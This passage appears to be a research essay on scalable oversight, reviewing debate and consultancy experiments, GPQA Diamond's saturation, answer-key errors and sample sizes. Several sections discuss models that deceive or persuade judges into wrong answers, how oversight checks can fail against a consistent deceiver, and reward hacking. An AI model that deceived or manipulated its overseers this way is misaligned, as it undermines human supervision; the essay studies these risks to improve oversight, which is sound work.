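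Cotra anticipated that models would overtake the best people and suggested giving specialists the same help as the non-experts. If the oversight method works, the two groups should reach similar results, because those results would depend on the method rather than on what each group already knew. A large difference would show that the method had failed. Agreement would be harder to interpret, since a persuasive model could lead both groups to the same wrong answer.

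### Supervising a weaker model instead

Researchers could supervise an older or smaller model instead of a leading one. A model that scores around 39% on Diamond, as GPT-4 did when GPQA came out, still falls between the non-experts and the specialists. It would also make enough mistakes to give a useful estimate of how often a judge corrects them.

Cotra's original argument supports this approach. She saw no particular reason why a method that works in several subjects and for people of different abilities should stop working when the model goes from slightly below the best people to slightly above them. Researchers could also discard methods that fail even with a weak model before testing them on a strong one.

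Success would be harder to interpret, partly because deference to a weak model is easy to beat. When the model is right 39% of the time, a judge only needs a c/r above 0.64 to do better. A judge who wrongly rejected 30% of the right answers and corrected 20% of the wrong ones would still slightly outperform deference. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same judge would do far worse than deference, so the experimenter would need to report both rates.

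A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to catch. Many of the successes in Study 1 depended on contradictions between GPT-3.5's answers. As Recchia and colleagues point out, looking for contradictions would not work against a model that makes the same error consistently or one that is competent at deception. On the enzyme question, a weak model might answer in one conversation that the drug binds the enzyme in either state and in the next that it binds only the substrate-bound enzyme. A stronger model that misinterpreted the second measurement might give the same argument for C every time.

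The judge will also behave differently, because she has much less reason to examine each answer when the last 20 were correct than when the model is usually wrong. Researchers could recreate this situation with a weak model by choosing questions so that it gets 95% of each participant's set right. This would test whether people stay alert when mistakes are rare, but the mistakes would still be those of a weak model.

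A more informative experiment would use several models of increasing accuracy with the same questions and comparable groups of judges. To beat deference to the model, judges need a ratio above 0.64 for GPT-4, which scored 39%, above about 3.5 for o1, which scored 78%, and above about 20 for today's best models. Researchers could see whether the judges' ratio rises with the required ratio. If it stayed at 3, for example, the method would beat deference only for models below 75% accuracy.

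## Debate when the debaters already know the answer

Judges struggle to do better than accepting a strong model's answer, but they can't simply defer to the model in an assigned-answer debate because it argues for both answers. On the enzyme question, one copy of the model might defend B and another C. Each copy writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, then reads and responds to the other's statements in later rounds. After a fixed number of rounds, often three, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer, which the researchers check against the key.

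If the researchers put the answers in random order, a judge who always believes the first debater will be right half the time, however good the model is. Any accuracy above 50% has to come from the debate or from what the judge already knew. Researchers can separate the two by having judges answer the same two-option questions without a debate. This solo score replaces the deference baseline as the score that judges with a debate have to beat.

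### Debates about stories the judge could not read

The strongest results for debate come from QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters as stand-ins for capable future models. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short, verified quotations. Judges could ask for more rounds, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Without this penalty, the debaters could eventually have quoted the whole story.

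Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The judges began with almost no idea of the answer, initially giving each option a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy several months after they started collecting debates.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing and deceiving, or that their instructions had not drawn out its ability.

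Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had more success with model debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, write 16 drafts of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive.

| Accuracy on QuALITY | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the story | 60% | 48% |
| Assigned consultancy | 78% | 54% |
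| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Alone, with the story | at least 89% (estimate) | 92.5% |

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Khan and colleagues also found that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging for oversight, since developers will keep making models more persuasive.

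The mistakes in the human debates fit this pattern. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of judges' errors in debates to the honest debater missing an argument or a piece of evidence, and a better debater would miss fewer. In consultancies, they attributed 52% of errors to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which better consultants would do more often.

A gullible judge may partly explain the contrast between the two trends. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk reviewing these experiments, Julian Michael notes that Khan's model judge believed consultants about 90% of the time. He adds that a later study trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate.

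### What hiding the story contributed

Debate raised accuracy 28 points above the solo score for both people and models. But part of that gain may have come from the debaters finding the right passage rather than from their exchange of arguments.

Khan and colleagues tested this by running debates in which the debaters could only quote, could only argue, or could do both. The model judge was most accurate when it saw quotations alone, less accurate when it also saw arguments, and least accurate when it saw arguments without verified quotations, which made it easier for a debater defending the wrong answer to lie. Extra rounds of debate didn't help. Of the human judges who completed a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

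*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, provides the broadest comparison between tasks with and without a hidden text. It covers nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could. Five were closed tasks, in which everyone saw the same material, and one included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged the text tasks.

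When there was a hidden text, debate beat the solo score for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But all four judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On closed tasks, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge's solo score on closed tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
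| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The gain for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that debate helps. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, chance would still produce at least one p-value this low about one time in seven. Khan and colleagues had also tried debate without a hidden text, using GPT-4 debaters and a weaker judge, Claude 2. On MMLU, the judge did no better with the debates than alone.

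These tasks differ from QuALITY in more than the hidden text, so comparing the results can't show exactly how much hiding the story contributed. But none of the closed tasks showed a gain close to 28 points, so the hidden story probably accounts for most of that gain.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than model judges do when no information is hidden from them. Carro and colleagues report that, in debates about scientific and technological discoveries, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% (p = 0.028), while the weaker model judges failed to correct themselves. But the human judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing alone would have produced more than half of that improvement.

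The judge's reasoning may be the main obstacle on closed tasks. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates from a logic task in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly, and traced 11 of the failures to the judge's own logical errors. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use the objection. In Khan's debates about stories, by contrast, the honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to 67% of the human judges' mistakes. Better debaters might use evidence better, but they won't help much if the judge can't follow a correct objection. Twelve debates on one artificial task are too few to show how far this finding applies to other tasks.

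### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Debate beat assigned consultancy on all of Kenton's tasks, including the closed ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that this amounts only to finding that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when, half the time, they hear only the wrong one.

Double consultancy is a better control because the judge hears one consultant argue for each answer, but the consultants don't respond to each other. If debate still does better, the gain must come from the debaters responding to each other. Recchia and colleagues report that the researchers who introduced this baseline found it the strongest they tried.

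Kenton and colleagues also examined open consultancy. On closed tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose to defend the right answer 84% of the time. Judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. In open debate, where a second debater had to oppose the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also somewhat more of the right ones. For the weaker judges, the net effect was lower overall accuracy on closed tasks.

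Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to measuring oversight methods by judge accuracy, because always deferring to a mostly truthful model, a strategy they call OpenTrust, would score higher than any real oversight method with a weak judge. In a small check on grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer over 90% of the time.

Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much a model gains by telling the truth. Researchers have the model argue for the true answer and record the probability, p(true), that the judge gives to that answer. They then have it argue for the false answer and record the probability, p(false), that the judge gives to the false one. The measure is

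ln p(true) − ln p(false).

Suppose a judge gives an honest consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 and a dishonest consultant's answer 0.6. Honesty then gives the model a small advantage in log probability, ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. In a debate between identical debaters arguing simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever of them is honest. If she gives the true answer 0.8, the false one gets 0.2 and the difference is about 1.39.

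The researchers tested the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored highest, and consultancy scored below the judge working alone. The judge did better when it read a single argument without asking questions than it did with consultancy, so the researchers suspect that conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. The test is small, and GPT-4o mini can probably solve many such problems itself, so the results are weak evidence about a judge who doesn't know the answers.

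The agent score difference suits a saturated question set because it doesn't need a model that makes mistakes. But a method can give honesty a large advantage and still be less accurate than simply trusting today's models, which are mostly truthful. The measure is therefore more useful for judging whether a method would encourage truthfulness in a model that might otherwise deceive, provided that a model told to lie behaves like one that chooses to.

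### Debates on GPQA itself

GPQA would seem a natural next step after QuALITY, yet few published debate experiments have used it.

Khan and colleagues informally tried debate on GPQA when GPT-4 scored below 40% on it. They reported no accuracy figures, only that the debaters lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively and so didn't help the judge. They recommended retrying debates between strong models and weaker judges with the next generation of models, especially on difficult sets such as GPQA.

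Kenton and colleagues made two of their nine tasks from GPQA, using the full dataset rather than only Diamond. One was a closed task. In the other, the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the right answer, but the judge couldn't see the explanation. Comparing the two could show how much a hidden text adds when the questions come from the same source. However, the paper reports results for GPQA alone only in charts, and its significance tests combine them with results from other tasks. GPQA supplied one-fifth of the closed questions, so the tests don't establish whether debate helped on GPQA itself. Michael's talk lists GPQA among the closed tasks on which debate produced no positive results.

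*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a 2024 blog post, reports another failure on GPQA with judges that had no special training. GPQA's main set, which has 448 questions, was too small for training the judges. The training eventually used 500 debates, with another 1,000 for testing.

The post's main experiment therefore used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, reduced to two for the debates. Both weak judges improved after training on debates. The comparison is with the same models trained on the same questions without debates:

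| Trained judge | Without debates | With debates between copies of GPT-4o | With the best of four drafts of each argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20% | 73.15% | 75.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.25% | 79.75% |

GPT-3.5 with this training did better without debates than untrained GPT-3.5 did with them. The earlier failures on closed tasks may therefore have been due as much to untrained judges as to the questions.

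In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model critiqued a stronger model's answers to Diamond questions so that the stronger model could revise them. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 50.51% to 51.99%, or about three questions. The share of questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 83.84% to 90.40%, but random guessing among four options would reach 99% on that measure. The experiment had no judge, so it did not test whether critique helps a supervisor assess answers.

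None of these experiments used human judges, which is surprising given how thoroughly the question set's makers tested it on non-experts. The set is now saturated, so researchers have missed the chance to run experiments with human judges while the leading models were still making many mistakes on it.

Saturation also means that an honest debater will now usually know enough to make its case, which removes the obstacle Khan and colleagues encountered. In this respect, GPQA is better suited to assigned-answer debate now than when it came out.

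### What saturation takes away

A debate can add almost nothing to the accuracy of a judge that is itself a leading model. Assuming the top model in Vals AI's table guesses on every question it can't answer, it would score about 97% on two-option questions without a debate. Researchers will have trouble finding a model judge that can follow a difficult scientific argument but can't already answer most of the questions.

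A leading model told to defend a wrong answer can usually identify it as false. Khan and colleagues found that models in this position often conceded, probably because developers had trained them to be honest. Models conceded less often on QuALITY, where debaters can find plausible quotations for either side in a long story. New instructions did not solve the problem on sets such as MMLU.

Concessions can make debate look much better than it is. If the dishonest debater gives up every time, the judge can score 100% even though the debate has tested nothing. Experimenters using GPQA should therefore report how often debaters concede, and perhaps use models trained to be helpful but not honest. Khan observed models from 2023, so today's models may behave differently.

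Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when it had been told to defend it. They suggest this is because models choose wrong answers mainly on harder questions. If the top model were assigned a wrong answer on all 198 Diamond questions, 189 would be questions it normally gets right. Judges might do well on these and still miss many of the mistakes the model makes on its own.

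This is only a partial loss, because researchers proposed debate largely as protection against models that deceive their supervisors, and a debater that knowingly defends a falsehood is a reasonable test of that protection. But debates between two models that are both unsure of the answer become rare, and in those debates the exchange might help the judge see which model has the better reasons.

GPQA has been public for years, but a low solo score is some evidence that a model judge hasn't memorised the answers. GPT-3.5 scores 30.56% on Diamond, so even if its training data included the questions, it has memorised few of the answers.

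GPQA's non-experts searched the web before models could answer most of the questions. A human judge searching today might find an answer written by a model that scores above 90% on Diamond, or ask a chatbot. It isn't clear how often this would happen, but researchers can't assume that the original non-expert scores still apply to judges with web access.

Banning web access would solve this, but it would also leave judges unable to check the debaters' claims. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to depend on verifiable evidence, because otherwise a dishonest debater can invent facts to support its answer. On the enzyme question, the debater defending C might claim that a drug binding both states equally well would also halve the amount of substrate needed. A judge without a textbook would have only the other debater's argument to weigh against that claim. As a compromise, researchers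 could give judges a fixed collection of textbooks and papers and let the debaters quote from it. They would first need to check that judges can't find the answers in it by themselves.

### Judges who still know too little

Older models score low enough as judges that a debate could still help them considerably. The table below gives estimates of their scores on two-option questions, assuming that each judge either knows the answer or guesses at random.

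| Possible judge | Diamond score, four options | Estimated score, two options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.56% | 54% |
| Original non-experts | at most 33.3% | at most 56% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 50.25% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 53.79% | 69% |
| Top model in Vals AI's table, for comparison | 95.45% | 97% |

These estimates are rough, because models pick some wrong options more often than others. Experimenters should measure the solo score directly on the pairs of answers they use. But even if the estimates are several points off, a GPT-3.5 judge working alone would still score around 40 points below the debaters.

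A judge as old as GPT-3.5 may be too weak to follow the debate. Its accuracy in Khan's experiments fell significantly after two rounds, and the researchers recommended using a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* found something similar when it compared debate with a procedure in which two models work through their disagreement together. The weakest judge scored 6.3 points higher with the collaborative procedure, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. If a GPT-3.5 judge fails on GPQA, the cause could be the debate method or the judge's poor reasoning.

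Some evidence suggests that weak judges can still benefit from debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) deliberately weakened a judge whose verdicts were used to train a model. Letting the first debater answer the second one's criticism helped this judge, and the trained model became almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Researchers could also train the judge. GPQA is too small for this, but they could train a judge on debates about MMLU-Pro and then test it on GPQA Diamond. Whether the skill would transfer to harder questions is unknown.

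GPT-4o may be a better compromise, since it reasons better than GPT-3.5 but still gets about half of the Diamond questions wrong. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B also scores 50% in Vals AI's table. Anyone can download it, so an experiment that uses it as the judge can still be repeated if a company withdraws access.

People from outside the field are probably the best judges for GPQA, because they can follow an argument without knowing the answer. In Khan's experiments, human judges were more accurate than model judges under every method. They are also expensive, and the study paid for over a thousand hours of judging. Its main human test used only 47 questions, while GPQA's Diamond subset has 198.

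A useful experiment would compare people's solo scores with their scores after debates and after double consultancies, using the same questions but different people for each condition. The researchers should check beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, as *When does debate help a weak judge* recommends for debates used in training. They would also need to check the answer key, because wherever it is wrong, they would tell the honest debater to defend a wrong answer and mark the judge down for rejecting it.

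## Errors in the answer key when scores are near the maximum

An answer key has an error when a question's recorded answer is wrong or the question has no single right answer. A few such errors made little difference when GPT-4 missed more than half of GPQA Diamond. But the top model in Vals AI's table misses only nine questions, and the best review of the answer key found seven doubtful questions.

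### How many recorded answers are wrong

Rein puts the share of valid Diamond questions between 74% and 100%. The lower figure is the rate at which experts agreed with the answer key on the extended set, after allowing for mistakes they admitted. Diamond's selection rule would give the upper figure if agreement between experts guaranteed a valid question, but a validator can pick the recorded answer for the wrong reason. Rein guesses that this is rare, which would put Diamond near the top of the range, though he has not measured it.

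The estimated error rate among validated questions depends heavily on that guess. If 26% of the extended set is faulty, and validators match a faulty key only by luck, one time in four, then about 3% of the questions on which two validators both match the key will be faulty. If shared misconceptions lead them to match a faulty key half the time, the figure is 15%. Specialists in the same field have often learned from the same textbooks, so their agreement probably isn't fully independent.

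A faulty question can still have a usable answer key. Rein describes a physics question that misused a technical term and had a wrong coefficient in its recorded answer. Experts could still identify the intended answer by ruling out the others. The second validator had pointed out the wording, but too late for the writer to revise it. A flaw like this hardly affects a model's score, but it could matter more in a debate, because a debater arguing against the recorded answer could truthfully point out that the coefficient is wrong.

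For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had 20 specialists, 17 of them with relevant PhDs, review GPQA Diamond. The researchers marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. In several of these cases, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt.

Seven is more likely to be too low than too high. The specialists reviewed a step-by-step version of the writer's own explanation, so they could overlook a mistake more easily than if they had first answered the question themselves. For three of the questions that stayed in the set, they confirmed only that the new version had added no errors, and gave no opinion on the original. Seven could still be too high, since a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong.

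Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys by analysing the answers of 114 models. Item response theory is a statistical method for analysing exams. It gives each test taker, here a model, an ability score, and describes each question by a curve:

chance of matching the key = floor + (ceiling − floor) × S.

S rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. The floor is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. Two more numbers, the question's difficulty and its steepness, determine where S rises and how sharply:

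S = 1/(1 + exp(−steepness × (ability − difficulty))).

On a sound question, the ceiling should be close to 1. Suppose the key wrongly gave C for the enzyme question. Weak models would guess and match the key about a quarter of the time, while strong models would choose B and almost never match it, so the curve would fall as ability increased. To detect this, Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and flag the question if the second fit matches the models' answers better.

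The test flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions in Land and Bikel's data. They describe Diamond as requiring both validators to be right, which may be why they have fewer than 198 questions. Across all seven benchmarks in the study, a language model that weighed the arguments on each side classed 81% of flagged items as mislabelled or subjective. Land and Bikel did not try this on GPQA, because judging its questions takes expertise in the subject. They assumed that all its keys were correct and counted the six as false alarms, so their study does not show whether those six keys are wrong.

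Some of the six flags are also very weak. If all 114 models answered independently, their answers to the most suspicious question would be millions of times more probable under the falling curve than under the rising curve, but their answers to the least suspicious would be less than twice as probable. The real ratios are smaller, because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

A curve can also fall when the key is correct, because weak models may guess at random while stronger ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer. GPQA's wrong options are meant to have this effect. Land and Bikel acknowledge that this can't be distinguished from a wrong key using the models' answers, and recommend treating the flagged questions as a list to review. The test can also miss a wrong key that strong models have learned to match. Six in 165 is almost the same rate as seven in 198, but this doesn't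 confirm either figure, since the two lists may contain different questions.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a self-published audit by an independent researcher who relied heavily on models, claims a much higher rate, with at least 26% of Diamond defective, or about 51 questions. It is unlikely that all of these have wrong keys, because the top model disagrees with the key on only nine questions and would have to give the same wrong answer as the key on at least 42. The claim is more believable if most of the defects leave the intended answer recognisable, but such defects would also do less damage to an experiment. The reviewers' 3.5% is a better working figure.

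### When the model gives its own answers

If all seven doubtful questions have wrong keys and the top model answers all seven correctly, only two of its nine apparent mistakes are real.

A perfect judge would accept 196 of the model's answers and correct the other two. She would get credit for 191 questions, only two more than if she had accepted everything. Her measured correction rate would be 22%, or two of the nine answers marked wrong under the key, although she had caught every real mistake. A judge who replaced all nine with the key's answers would score 100% but be wrong on seven of them. Developers who chose an oversight method by these scores would favour the one that led judges to repeat the key's mistakes.

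This is the worst case for counting the model's mistakes. At the other extreme, the model gives the key's wrong answer on all seven questions. All nine apparent mistakes are real, and seven of its apparently correct answers are also wrong, for a total of 16. A judge who caught those seven would be marked down for rejecting answers that the key counts as correct. A score of 95.45% is therefore consistent with anywhere from two to 16 real mistakes.

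Nobody knows where in this range the top model falls. If it is as reliable on the seven questions as on the others, it will get nearly all of them right, which is close to the worst case. But the model may share a misconception that the writer and the validators had. Rein also expects models that pass the ceiling set by valid questions to improve mainly by predicting question writers' mistakes. The questions are also public, so a model may have memorised the recorded answers.

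*VeRA* (2026) provides weak evidence against memorisation. It compared 16 models on the Diamond questions and on 871 variants of them. The models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants, but would probably have done worse on the variants if they had relied on memorised answers. However, language models checked the variants' answers, and the study does not treat the comparison as a test of familiarity. The 16 models also scored well below today's best.

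The worst case follows from how an own-answer experiment selects its material. It studies the questions on which the model and the key disagree, and a wrong key produces a disagreement whenever the model is right. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula that applies here:

share of apparent mistakes due to the key = π × c / f.

Here π is the share of all questions with a wrong key, c is the share of those questions on which the model disagrees with the key, and f is the share of all questions on which it disagrees. In the worst case, c is 1, and key errors explain 3.5% × 1 / 4.5%, or about 78%, of the top model's apparent mistakes, the same seven out of nine as before. For GPT-4 when GPQA came out, the same key errors could explain at most 6%. This maximum has risen because models make fewer real mistakes, not because the key has become worse.

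Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the photographs that all 66 of his image classifiers got wrong. The formula doesn't depend on the subject, though photographs are not much like expert science questions. Similarly, in physics, experts hired for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures on three question sets to faulty questions, keys or grading.

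In Adversarial MedQA, another part of *FindTheFlaws*, experts checked such a selection. The dataset has 319 questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers chose 255 because a version of GPT-4 had disagreed with the key and 64 because it had agreed. Two clinicians then answered each question with internet access, taking a median of 29 minutes. On 97 questions, or 30%, neither chose the key's answer.

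That is too high to use as an estimate of wrong keys. Recchia and colleagues point out that the clinicians may have been mistaken, or may have followed British practice where the exam assumed American practice. The clinicians had also seen GPT-4's answer, which may have swayed them. Partway through, the researchers began warning them that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician matched the key 46% of the time before the warning and 58% afterwards, while the others showed no significant change. The study had no comparison group of unselected questions, so we don't know how much the selection added. Still, choosing questions a model missed can leave researchers with a set in which nearly a third of the keys are in doubt, even after two clinicians have spent half an hour on each question.

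Apparent mistakes can also come from the scoring software. *The Metanym Game* (2026) includes a run of Diamond that first limited responses to 2,048 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the model family that leads Vals AI's table, scored 82 out of 198, largely because 103 of its responses ended without a readable answer. The researchers raised the limit and asked those questions again, but 13 responses were still unreadable and counted as wrong. Those 13 responses contain no answer for a judge to evaluate, and they outnumber the nine apparent mistakes in Vals AI's results.

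Own-answer experiments on Diamond are therefore no longer worth running with a leading model. If only two of the model's mistakes are real, an experimenter would need about 17,000 similar questions for each method to collect the 170 real mistakes required to detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%. With a model that still misses half of the set, seven errors in the answer key would account for at most 7% of the apparent mistakes, and an experimenter could tolerate or correct them.

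### When researchers assign the answers

In an assigned-answer debate, the number of wrong answers doesn't depend on the model, so key errors do much less damage. Suppose the judge chooses between two options, and let p be the probability that she chooses the one that is really right. If a share e of the keys is wrong, and the right answer to each of those questions is the other option, her measured accuracy is

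(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

The first term covers questions with a correct key, and the second covers questions with a wrong key, on which she gets credit only when she is mistaken. If she is right with probability p₁ under one method and p₂ under another, the measured difference is (1 − 2e)(p₁ − p₂). When e is 3.5%, the factor 1 − 2e is 0.93. True accuracies of 70% and 80% are then measured as 68.6% and 77.9%, which reduces a ten-point advantage to 9.3 points.

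The formula assumes that one of the two options is always right, but experimenters often pick the second option at random from the three marked wrong. When the key is wrong, this includes the right answer only a third of the time. The rest of the time, both debaters defend wrong answers, and the method probably has little effect on which one the judge prefers. If it has no effect, the factor becomes 1 − 4e/3, and a ten-point advantage shrinks only to about 9.5 points. If the experimenter instead picks the answer that strong models give most often other than the recorded one, the options will usually include the right answer when the key is wrong, and the original factor of 1 − 2e will apply.

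The formula also assumes that the method helps equally on questions with right and wrong keys. It might help more on those with wrong keys, for example if a leading model assigned to defend the recorded answer concedes that it is false. Suppose debate moves judges 50 points towards the truth on questions with a wrong key and ten points on the rest. The true average gain is 11.4 points, but the gain measured against the key is only 7.9. Experimenters should note every question on which the debater defending the recorded answer concedes, since that answer may be wrong.

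Finally, the key errors must affect both methods equally. Using the same questions for both means they are scored against the same number of wrong keys. If researchers split Diamond into halves and use a different method on each, one half might contain five of the seven faulty questions and the other only two.

Under the formula's assumptions, the better method still scores higher as long as fewer than half the keys are wrong. Even at a 26% error rate, the most pessimistic reading of Rein's range, a true ten-point advantage would be measured as 4.8 points. Diamond's key is good enough for assigned-answer experiments that look for large differences, and at the reviewers' error rate the correction is small.

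### How many questions a comparison needs

Scores are subject to sampling error as well as errors in the answer key, because the 198 questions are only a sample of those that specialists could have written. For an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or about 1.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about three points either way. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84.8% in Epoch AI's tests, the formula gives a standard error of 2.55 points, close to the 2.6 that Epoch AI reports.

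Adding questions reduces sampling error, but it reduces the distortion from key errors only if the new questions have a better key. The share of questions with doubtful keys, 3.5%, is already more than twice the standard error of a top score.

Small improvements near the maximum are hard to detect. An experimenter needs about 1,500 questions for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 95% to 97% at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 290 for a rise from 70% to 80%. These figures assume a different set of questions for each method. The next table shows how key errors increase the second figure, under the same assumptions as the 1 − 2e formula.

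| Share of wrong keys | Measured accuracies (true values 70% and 80%) | Measured difference | Questions needed for each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% and 80.0% | 10.0 points | 290 |
| 3.5% | 68.6% and 77.9% | 9.3 points | 350 |
| 10% | 66.0% and 74.0% | 8.0 points | 510 |
| 26% | 59.6% and 64.4% | 4.8 points | 1,600 |

Even with an error-free answer key, GPQA Diamond is too small to detect a ten-point difference in accuracy between two methods. With 198 verdicts for each method, accuracy would have to rise from 70% to about 82% for an experimenter to detect it, or to about 83% if 3.5% of the answers in the key are wrong.

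Using the same questions for both methods helps somewhat, but not enough to make comparisons near the maximum reliable. On Diamond, a rise from 95% to 97% means about four more correct verdicts. Even if four verdicts improved and none got worse, chance alone would produce a split this uneven one time in eight. A result below the 5% threshold needs at least six changes, all in the same direction.

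Eight judges per question would produce 1,584 verdicts for each method, but these would still cover the same 198 questions and, in an own-answer experiment, the same nine apparent mistakes. Adding judges would give a more precise estimate of how people respond to those nine answers but little evidence about how the method handles other mistakes. Any error in the answer key would also count against all eight judges.

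### Rechecking the key and removing questions

The simplest remedy is to leave out the seven doubtful questions. In an assigned-answer experiment, this raises sampling error by less than 2%. In an own-answer experiment, it removes correct answers that the key marks wrong, but it doesn't add real mistakes to study. In the worst case, the top model would have only two mistakes left among 191 questions.

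Removing every question that Land and Bikel's test flagged would be unwise. If strong models agree on a convincing wrong answer, that question is one of the most valuable in the set, because oversight has to catch that kind of mistake. Deleting it would make both the model and the judge look better than they are. The same applies to the screening rule in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which flags a medical question when all twelve models miss it and at least eight give the same answer. Rules like these are an easy way to choose which questions experts should read first, but they don't replace expert review.

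Rechecking only the model's misses creates a different bias. To save reviewers' time, Ansari and colleagues did this on four of their six physics sets, sending experts only the questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had counted as wrong. This finds wrong keys that denied the model credit but overlooks those that gave it undeserved credit, so the corrected score can only go up. On Diamond, experts would need to check just nine questions to find out whether the worst case is true, but this would not reveal where the model had matched a wrong key. For an own-answer experiment, researchers should mix the misses with some of the apparent successes and not tell the reviewers which are which.

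The reviewers should also answer each question before they see the key or any model's answer, given what may have happened with Adversarial MedQA. They could then compare the arguments for the competing answers without knowing where each came from. The only way Rein could think of to measure how often validators agree with the writer by mistake was to have them talk through every question together. That would be slow, but rechecking Diamond is affordable. Having two specialists spend an hour on each of the 198 questions would cost about $40,000 at the wages Rein paid, a third of what GPQA cost to produce.

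Even a careful review will probably miss some errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistics to pick out 50 suspicious questions from sets that another team had already revised. An expert who read them found 16 invalid questions that the revision had missed.

Reviewers can also repair a faulty question. Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of the 50 questions in a set on condensed matter physics, 29 of them after repairs such as correcting the recorded answer or stating a missing assumption. Saving questions is worthwhile for Diamond because the set is small. Correcting the key leaves the question unchanged, but rewording a question may make it easier, and GPQA tested non-experts only on the original wording. Researchers would need to measure judges' solo scores again on any reworded questions.

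Whichever remedy researchers choose, they should decide which questions to remove or correct before they see any judge's verdicts, and report results under both the original and the revised key. In an assigned-answer experiment with a large effect, the two results should be close. If they differ by more than a few points, the experiment depends too heavily on a handful of disputed questions.

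## Harder questions and solutions with planted errors

Even with a perfect answer key, GPQA Diamond would contain very few questions that the leading models get wrong. Researchers who want to keep using expert-written material can look for harder questions, or they can give the judge a solution that contains an error and ask her to find it.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set built from questions that models could not answer. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions for a share of $500,000 in prizes. The public set has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. About three-quarters require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% when the set came out in January 2025.

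*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the set thirteen months later, and the best scored 40.4%. Newer models probably score higher. An own-answer experiment needs a model that knows enough to be worth consulting but still makes plenty of mistakes, and a model scoring about 40% fits that description, but the set's answer key is a problem.

Contributors had to try each question on several models, and a question went to human reviewers only if the models failed. A wrong answer key helps a question pass this filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If 5% of the attempts had a wrong key that no model matched, all of those questions, about 3,500, would pass and make up about 27% of what reached the reviewers.

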